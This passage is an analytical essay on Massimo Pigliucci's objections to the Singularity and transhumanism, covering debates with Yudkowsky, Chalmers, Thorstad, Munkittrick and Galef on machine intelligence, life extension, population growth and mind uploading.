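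In the same post Pigliucci wrote that AI had "little progress to show after decades of attempts". He thought this was probably because human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. Several people accused him of vitalism, the long-discredited belief that living things depend on forces outside ordinary physics. He called this "baloney" in a postscript. He holds that intelligence and consciousness result from the activity of a physical brain, and he meant only that brains are not directly analogous to computers. He accepted that an algorithm can be any method of solving a particular problem in a finite number of steps, but asked which problem a brain is supposed to solve, such as survival or what to have for dinner. He said that a term has no explanatory value if it is broad enough to cover everything.

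So Pigliucci is not a vitalist, but the argument is still weak. One reader pointed out that a machine with eyes would need algorithms to pick out edges, colours and objects, and asked what other kinds of problem an AI would have to solve. Pigliucci offered his taste in art and his attraction to some women and not others, which he understands but is not convinced are computable. But people can't state the rules they use to recognize a face either, and computers recognize faces. Chalmers adds that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on special quantum processes, as the physicist Roger Penrose believes, engineers might build artificial systems that use them too.

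The remark about little progress is badly out of date. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. By November 2026 the public models that METR tests had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. All of these systems run on digital computers. Pigliucci could say that they are just better at particular tasks, as he said of Deep Blue. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while current models write software, answer physics questions and hold conversations.

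### Simulated sugar

Pigliucci and Yudkowsky debated in 2010 on the video site Bloggingheads.tv. They kept coming back to photosynthesis as they tried, according to MIRI's *New Transcript*, to examine the assumptions that decide whether a Singularity is plausible.

Pigliucci said that scientists understand photosynthesis very well and can simulate its reactions in a computer, but "the one thing you're not going to get out of the simulation is sugar". The process needs certain chemicals as well as a certain logical structure, and he suspects that the mind does too. This conflicts with functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, regardless of the material that does it. In the 2011 comments, Pigliucci drew a parallel with life based on silicon, which has a much more limited chemistry than carbon. He said that such life may be possible, but that this is far from obvious.

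Yudkowsky replied that a system is intelligent if it solves problems over a sufficiently broad range of areas, because that is what people mean by "intelligent". On this view it makes no sense to ask whether the system is only simulating intelligence, because simulated intelligence is still intelligence, just as a simulated sum is still a sum.

Viewers on Less Wrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, complained that Pigliucci conflated intelligence with consciousness and that he and Yudkowsky talked past each other. Ian Pollock made the same complaint to Pigliucci in 2011 and called the debate a game of "burden-of-proof hot potato", though he thought Pigliucci had won rhetorically. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was the one who didn't understand. Pigliucci denied that his argument was incoherent and cheerfully accepted the rhetorical victory.

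Pollock was right that these are two questions. The analogy fails for intelligence and does much better on the other question. The Singularity depends on machines that produce designs, proofs and plans, all of which are information. The blogger Disagreeable Me, who transcribed the sugar passage in *Consciousness is not like photosynthesis* (2013), compares the brain's output to a novel, which is the same novel in paperback or as an ebook, and adds that a simulated calculator is still a calculator. A commenter on the post applied this to the Singularity, arguing that if a computer can behave as a human brain does, it can do what human brains do, including develop AI, so biology is irrelevant.

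Chalmers stipulates the same position. For the purposes of his argument, he treats intelligence as wholly a matter of behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The analogy is harder to dismiss for consciousness, because nobody knows whether consciousness is more like a sum or more like sugar. Disagreeable Me regards it as an aspect of certain computations, so that any machine performing them would have it, but this is the point in dispute. In the comments, the blogger argued that if a brain could process the same information without being conscious, consciousness would have given no advantage for natural selection to favor, so the processing probably can't happen without it. A reader objected that evolution produces plenty of side effects, and that a clever biological brain may be easier to make with consciousness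 than without it. The blogger agreed that the argument was not conclusive.

Chalmers accepts part of Pigliucci's point. He says that even a perfect simulation of a brain is not a physical duplicate of it, because the simulation is made of silicon rather than neurons. But he thinks it would probably be conscious anyway, because it would have the same functional organization. Pigliucci's stated position in 2011 was more modest, and the analogy is good enough to support it. He said that the only conscious systems anyone knows of are biological, and that too many people confidently assert what is so far pure speculation.

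He kept his general view of the subject for at least the next few years. Pigliucci (2013), in *LessWrong on morality and logic*, described the Singularity and related ideas as "borderline pseudoscience", and later that year he defended the photosynthesis analogy against Disagreeable Me. He returned to consciousness, uploading and Kurzweil's six epochs in a later interview, Singularity Weblog's *Prof. Massimo Pigliucci*, where he also explained why he considers technology "the how not the why or what".

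### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, sets aside most of what Pigliucci and Chalmers disagreed about. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but denies that anyone has good reason to expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate after that. This is a stronger case than Pigliucci's, since a better definition of intelligence would not answer it. It also bears directly on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers was disappointed that none of his 26 commentators had focused on that thesis.

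Thorstad begins by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and then gives four reasons to expect growth to slow:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.
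- **Bottlenecks.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm and not the rest, the whole can run at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits.** The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Performance lags behind computing power.** Exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had kept pace with the number of transistors on a chip, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022.

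Thorstad also criticizes the example of Turing. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his case is weak evidence about whether gains would stay proportionate over many generations. Using the example also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since Thorstad says many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design an intelligent system.

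Thorstad's argument about performance is his weakest, because it depends on the choice of scale. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. He invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows consistent exponential growth, and METR's time horizon now does, at least for software tasks. Some of his criticism also addresses a much faster explosion than Chalmers needs. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad himself calculates that doubling every two years would produce a thousandfold increase in twenty years, and Chalmers requires only that the explosion happen "within decades".

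The point about ideas is harder to answer. Thorstad says the difficulty lies in the problems, not in who works on them, so AI researchers would face it too. But the chip industry sustained exponential improvement for four decades by using vastly more labour and money, and AI could make research labour very cheap. Ten thousand agents running for four days would do more work than one agent running continuously for a century. Chalmers had argued in 2012 that greater speed and numbers alone might produce something very close to AI++, even if the algorithms themselves could improve little. Bottlenecks would limit this, because extra agents don't help with a step they can't do or speed up.

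### Whether AI can improve AI

METR's results suggest that AI systems are uneven at such steps. GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others that take people about as long. Newer models designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. A single score for "research ability" would hide this unevenness, and people still have to do whatever the models can't.

The argument requires the ability to create more capable systems, and inventing a better way to train AI is closer to that ability. Researchers could test for it by giving a model a budget for experiments, asking it to invent a training method as good as a recent human one it had not seen, and measuring how much of the human method's gain it achieved.

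If a model that programs very well achieved little of that gain, programming ability would probably not be the G that Chalmers needs, or at least would not yet make a model equally good at improving AI. This result would be much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion, because the argument concerns systems that are better than people at creating AI.

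## Secular religion and the promises of transhumanism

Kurzweil promises that the growth of machine intelligence will free people from death. In his 2011 post, Pigliucci quotes several passages from Kurzweil to show why some people regard the movement as a secular religion. Kurzweil writes that he became aware of the Singularity through a "progressive awakening", and that people will gain power over their fates and live as long as they want. In his sixth epoch, the universe "wakes up" and becomes saturated with intelligence, which he calls its destiny. Pigliucci asks who laid out that destiny. When Kurzweil marvels at how finely balanced the physical constants are, Pigliucci is reminded of intelligent design.

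He also compares the six epochs with the great chain of being, the old ranking of everything that exists, from minerals through plants, animals and humans up to angels and God. On this reading, Kurzweil has replaced the angels with human-computer hybrids and God with the Singularity. The lower levels match only loosely, since Kurzweil's second epoch covers all of biology where the chain has only plants, and his fourth is technology where the chain has humans. The great chain was also a fixed order, while each of Kurzweil's epochs gives rise to the next. But both rank present-day humans partway up a scale with something godlike at the top, and such a ranking has no basis in biology.

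One reader objected that Kurzweil was using a metaphor, no more ridiculous than Stephen Hawking, an atheist, talking about knowing the mind of God. That defense works for the "awakening", but not for the literal forecast that intelligence will spread through the universe, perhaps by getting around the speed of light. Kurzweil calls getting around the speed of light "highly speculative". Pigliucci answers that it would violate a law of nature, which is what David Hume called a miracle.

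Resembling a religion does not make a forecast false. Broderick replies to this charge in one of the introductions to *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), the collection that contains Pigliucci's chapter on uploading. He grants that uploading echoes the hope of reincarnation, but argues that reincarnation requires a non-material essence that leaves the body, while uploading assumes there is no such essence, only the workings of a brain and body that someone might copy.

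The comparison with religion is more useful as a warning about motives, because people who badly want to avoid death may accept weak arguments that they can. A reader, Alexander, wrote that many people concerned about the Singularity worried less about their own deaths than about the future of humanity. Pigliucci answered that they struck him as "a bunch of narcissuses" who wanted to be immortal. When Alexander replied that many were highly altruistic, Pigliucci conceded that nobody could call them all selfish. Alexander also knew someone who gave most of his money to Yudkowsky's institute while putting its chance of failure at 90 percent, which would be an odd choice for someone mainly seeking immortality.

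### The Pigliucci paradox

Pigliucci ended the post with what he thought might be a knock-down argument. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi, at lunch with colleagues who thought the galaxy was probably full of intelligent life, asked where everybody was. The Milky Way is more than ten billion years old and about 100,000 light-years across, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, a small fraction of its age. Pigliucci applied the same reasoning to the Singularity. He saw no particular reason why Earth should be the planet that triggers it, and asked why a Singularity somewhere else hadn't already woken the universe up. He suggested calling this the "Pigliucci paradox".

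A reader named Dustin replied that the argument no more refutes the Singularity than Fermi's question refutes extraterrestrial life, and that the same explanations are available. Intelligent life may be extremely rare, may destroy itself first, or may think in ways that never lead to the necessary technology. Pigliucci agreed that Fermi's question has reasonable answers but denied that they apply to the Singularity. He argued that if a Singularity were that easy, it would have happened already, and "we would have noticed" a universe that had become aware.

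Pigliucci has a point that a universe saturated with intelligence would be hard to miss, whereas aliens might stay at home or keep quiet. But the rarity of intelligent life would explain equally well why we see no aliens and why we see no awakened universe. Kurzweil gives this explanation later in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he argues that humanity is probably alone. Pigliucci's insistence on the speed of light also weakens his argument. Astronomers see a galaxy a billion light-years away as it was a billion years ago, so if an awakening began there since then, no sign of it could have reached Earth.

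The paradox counts against the sixth epoch, particularly the idea that it is the universe's destiny. It is much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion on Earth, because one could have happened on a distant planet without producing anything visible from here. The absence of visible alien activity is evidence only against explosions that lead to expansion across space, and we would also see none if no other civilizations had arisen.

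### The argument with Munkittrick about ageing

Pigliucci's dispute with transhumanism began with ageing. Kyle Munkittrick, who wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank sympathetic to the movement, had called death a horror. Writing on Science 2.0 in July 2009, Pigliucci agreed with the sentiment, quoting Woody Allen's wish to achieve immortality by not dying, but disagreed with nearly everything Munkittrick inferred from death being a horror.

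Munkittrick had claimed that, by the logic of people who defend ageing, nobody should receive medical care after 30. Pigliucci called this a false dichotomy between refusing all technology and accepting all of it. He favors nuclear energy and opposes the atomic bomb, for example. Munkittrick replied that he was addressing a particular argument, that society benefits when death clears away the old. Anyone who believes this, he said, has no reason to prolong life once ageing begins. He described his target fairly, but his conclusion still doesn't follow, because someone could think that society needs turnover after about ninety years and still want doctors to treat a forty-year-old.

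Pigliucci also wrote that ageing and death are natural in multicellular organisms and follow from thermodynamics, so people can delay them but not avoid them. Munkittrick objected that high infant mortality is natural too. He compared the thermodynamic argument to creationists' misuse of the second law against evolution, which ignores that the Sun supplies ample energy for building order on Earth. He also asked why, if people can delay death at all, they can't delay it by 100,000 years. Pigliucci had given no reason, and thermodynamics sets no particular lifespan for a body that can take in energy and repair itself.

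Ending ageing would not make anyone immortal, though. If people stopped ageing but still had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of dying from something else, they would live 1,000 years on average. Of these people, 37 percent would live longer than that, but only about 1 in 22,000 would reach 10,000.

Pigliucci wrote that immortality would be unbearable because people would eventually run out of new things to do and have to watch the same movies and take the same vacations over and over. Munkittrick doubted that any healthy centenarian wishes for death out of boredom, given how much the world changes in a century. Centenarians are poor evidence about eternity, but a cure for ageing would not make people live forever. Both men also defend a right to die, which would allow people who became bored with life to end it.

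Pigliucci's objection about the quality of a longer life was stronger. Munkittrick had imagined people reaching old age at 100 and dying at 150, and Pigliucci found the prospect of fifty years of old age "ghastly". Munkittrick answered that the figures were a complete guess and that people might instead stay healthy until 130 and then decline for a year. The outcome would depend on the treatment, and neither man had evidence about that.

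On population, Pigliucci argued that people who live much longer consume more and have more children. He said that technology cannot improve exponentially forever in a finite world, and that women's education, not technology, explains falling birth rates in rich countries. Munkittrick saw no reason why technology must stop improving, or why it would stop before solving the problems that longer lives create. As with machine intelligence, how high the limit is matters more than whether there is one. But Munkittrick agreed with Pigliucci about social change, which he thought had to come first, and added that people who expected to live for centuries might take better care of the planet.

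### Galef's case and six objections

The following year, in the *Rationally Speaking* podcast episode *Transhumanism* (2010), Pigliucci and Julia Galef discussed whether the movement's goals were realistic and whether they were desirable. Pigliucci doubted that transhumanism needed a movement, and he saw no necessary objection in principle even to radical life extension or to changing people's genomes.

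Galef responded that influential people do object in principle. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argues that enhancement would destroy an essential humanity on which dignity and morality depend. The environmentalist Bill McKibben thinks meaning is closely linked to pain and transience. Several members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics held similar views. Michael Sandel warned that mastery over human nature would erode the sense of life as a gift, William Hurlbut called a preoccupation with anti-ageing technology "unmanly", and Leon Kass asked whether flowers would be beautiful if they did not wither.

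Galef replied that the human condition has changed steadily for millennia, and that even if human nature is fixed, it doesn't follow that people should preserve it. She noticed that much of this language came from Christianity, and asked whom secular writers were afraid of offending. She thought a movement was needed to oppose the belief that suffering and eighty-year lifespans are good.

Pigliucci shared her dislike of the Christian-sounding arguments but thought she had been unfair to Fukuyama, who objects to permanent changes in the human genome and not to medicine or agriculture. In October 2010, Pigliucci gave six objections of his own:

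1. The movement is irrelevant, because people will pursue anything that staves off disease and death whether or not anyone urges them to.
2. It is a form of futurism, and futurists are almost always wrong and have no influence on what gets built.
3. People already mismanage the environment and the economy, so it would be hubris to make irreversible changes to the genome without great caution.
4. A privileged few might control the technology, or use it for exploitation or war.
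5. Money and scientists are limited and should go first to famine and to curable diseases that kill millions.
6. People who live forever and keep reproducing on a finite planet would soon cause its collapse.

(He added a joking seventh, the prospect of Sarah Palin or Karl Rove living forever.)

The objection based on futurism's record is the only one about feasibility. The objections about hubris, access and ecology are ethical or practical worries about what would happen if the technology worked. The argument about priorities applies whether or not it works, since a failed search for immortality would also use up money. A critic can consistently hold that a technology probably won't work and would be dangerous if it did, although one reader doubted the value of discussing the ethics of an implausible technology.

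Pigliucci's arguments about irrelevance and priorities conflict. If people will pursue life extension regardless, it is pointless to tell them to spend the money on famine. When Galef said that he couldn't have it both ways, Pigliucci replied that whatever is possible will happen somewhere, as stem-cell research had continued abroad and in private laboratories despite American restrictions. Galef pointed out that the restrictions had still slowed the field, and that delays matter when people are dying. Pigliucci agreed that government opposition slows research. That concedes most of her case, because governments respond to public opinion and movements aim to change it.

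Two other readers, Eric and tonyf, thought the objections justified a movement, since somebody has to work out how to handle access, abuse and ecological damage. This is a good reply as long as transhumanists do that work. Mike Treder, writing for IEET, said they were seriously grappling with fairness and could pursue it alongside their own project. Pigliucci, who had already called the movement anti-humanist, did not believe they could do so without postponing that project. Alex SL, who often agreed with him, still saw no need for a movement, since the telephone had been invented without decades of conferences to promote it.

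The argument from priorities also applies to many other pursuits. A reader named Benny asked whether the money spent developing the iPad should have gone elsewhere, and Ian Pollock asked whether promoting rational thinking did more good than a large donation to fight tuberculosis. Pigliucci replied that he loved his iPad and did not want to rank every human effort, but that the transhumanists' ambitions were on a much larger scale. That difference in scale is a reason to limit spending on those ambitions, but not to eliminate it.

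### Population without death

The most precise dispute was over the ecological objection. Pigliucci had written that only "mandatory castration" could prevent collapse. A reader signing as "hmm" cited a United Nations forecast that world population would peak around 2050 and then decline. Pigliucci answered that such trends were barely relevant because radical life extension would cut the death rate. He was right that a forecast built on ordinary lifespans can't settle the question. But he also said biology and religion would keep birth rates up, though a year earlier he had credited education with lowering them dramatically.

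Suppose nobody dies and each couple has f children over their whole lives, however long those last. If one generation has N people, the next has N × f/2, the one after that has N × (f/2)², and so on. If f is below 2, the total population approaches N / (1 − f/2).

| Children per couple | Total population if nobody dies |
|---|---|
| 1 | approaches 2N |
| 1.5 | approaches 4N |
| 1.8 | approaches 10N |
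| 2 | grows by N every generation, without limit |
| 3 | 171N after ten generations |

So immortality does not make collapse inevitable, because ordinary contraception could prevent it. Another reader, Lance, accused Pigliucci of a false dichotomy between castration and catastrophe, the same fallacy Pigliucci had found in Munkittrick. However, the table partly supports Pigliucci's worry. If families averaged slightly fewer than two children, the population would still eventually grow tenfold, and people who stayed fertile for centuries might well have more children than people do now.

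### Uploading, copies and twins

Transhumanists who doubt that medicine can defeat death often hope to survive by uploading their minds. In the 2011 comments, Pigliucci argued that uploading would be suicide. He held that a person's identity requires continuity in space and time as well as continuity of memory and character, and that an upload would have only the memory and character. Like an identical twin, its survival might comfort a dying person but would not keep that person alive. He asked whether any supporter would upload if the original had to die. Alexander said that he would, provided the copy was better off. Pigliucci found this ethically and logically indefensible.

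He also accused uploaders of dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, because they treat the mind as software that can leave its hardware. The SelfAwarePatterns blog post *Massimo Pigliucci’s pessimistic view of mind uploading* answers that this is dualism only in the sense that an operating system is distinct from the computer running it. That seems right, because a pattern that can exist in several materials still needs one of them, so no immaterial mind is involved. Pigliucci himself compared the mind to chess, which he said can be played only on suitable boards, but a suitable board can be wooden, metal or virtual.

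The twin argument is harder to dismiss, and Chalmers accepts much of it. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines copying Dave's brain into a computer without harming Dave. The copy, DigiDave, does not seem to be Dave, and it is hard to see why killing Dave would turn DigiDave into him. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people might survive destructive uploading, but says he would hesitate to try it. He reports a 2009 survey of professional philosophers on a similar case, in which a teleporter destroys the original body and builds a duplicate from new matter. Of the philosophers surveyed, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent the view that the person dies.

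Chalmers is more confident about gradual replacement. In his example, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that any single replacement kills him, and if none does, the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months is still Dave. Chalmers argues similarly that Dave would stay conscious. If his consciousness faded while every part kept functioning as before, he would keep insisting that nothing had changed and would be badly wrong about his own experience. A critic can answer that many harmless-looking steps may add up to a death, just as removing single grains eventually destroys a heap. Chalmers acknowledges this objection but notes that it raises the question of whether the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain is also slowly killing people.

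In *Mind uploading* (2014), Pigliucci replies to Chalmers, whose chapter comes just before his in the same book. John Danaher, who assessed the exchange for IEET, divides it into the questions of whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. On consciousness, Pigliucci first attacks the theory that the mind is computation. He cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that only some mental processes are computational, and argues that Alan Turing's work on computability does not show that a computer can do everything a brain does. In the second part of his assessment, Danaher calls the use of Fodor little more than an appeal to authority. He thinks the point about Turing applies only to a narrow notion of computation that defenders of uploading don't need.

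Danaher gives more credit to the objection that neurons depend on particular chemistry and that a simulation may lack what matters in the original, as simulated photosynthesis does. Chalmers assumes that engineers could build a perfect functional equivalent of a brain, but nobody knows which details they would have to reproduce. Anyone can check from outside whether an artificial heart pumps blood, but there is no such check for consciousness. If engineers copied every detail to be safe, they would just be building another biological brain.

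Danaher thinks Chalmers wins the debate about identity. In his chapter, Pigliucci argues that destructive uploading must be suicide because non-destructive uploading produces only a copy. Chalmers had already made this point, and Pigliucci ignores gradual replacement.

But Pigliucci had answered that case in the 2011 comments. He guessed that replacing neurons with silicon would soon kill the patient, and said no thought experiment could show otherwise. He also accepted that a person survives when new atoms of the same kind gradually replace the old ones, since bodies do this anyway, so he doesn't think survival requires keeping the same matter. His disagreement with Chalmers about gradual uploading is therefore mostly about whether an artificial part could do everything a neuron does, and he was right that only experiments can answer that. Cochlear implants, which Danaher mentions, show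 that an artificial part can feed signals to a living brain, but they replace part of the ear and leave the brain's neurons in place.
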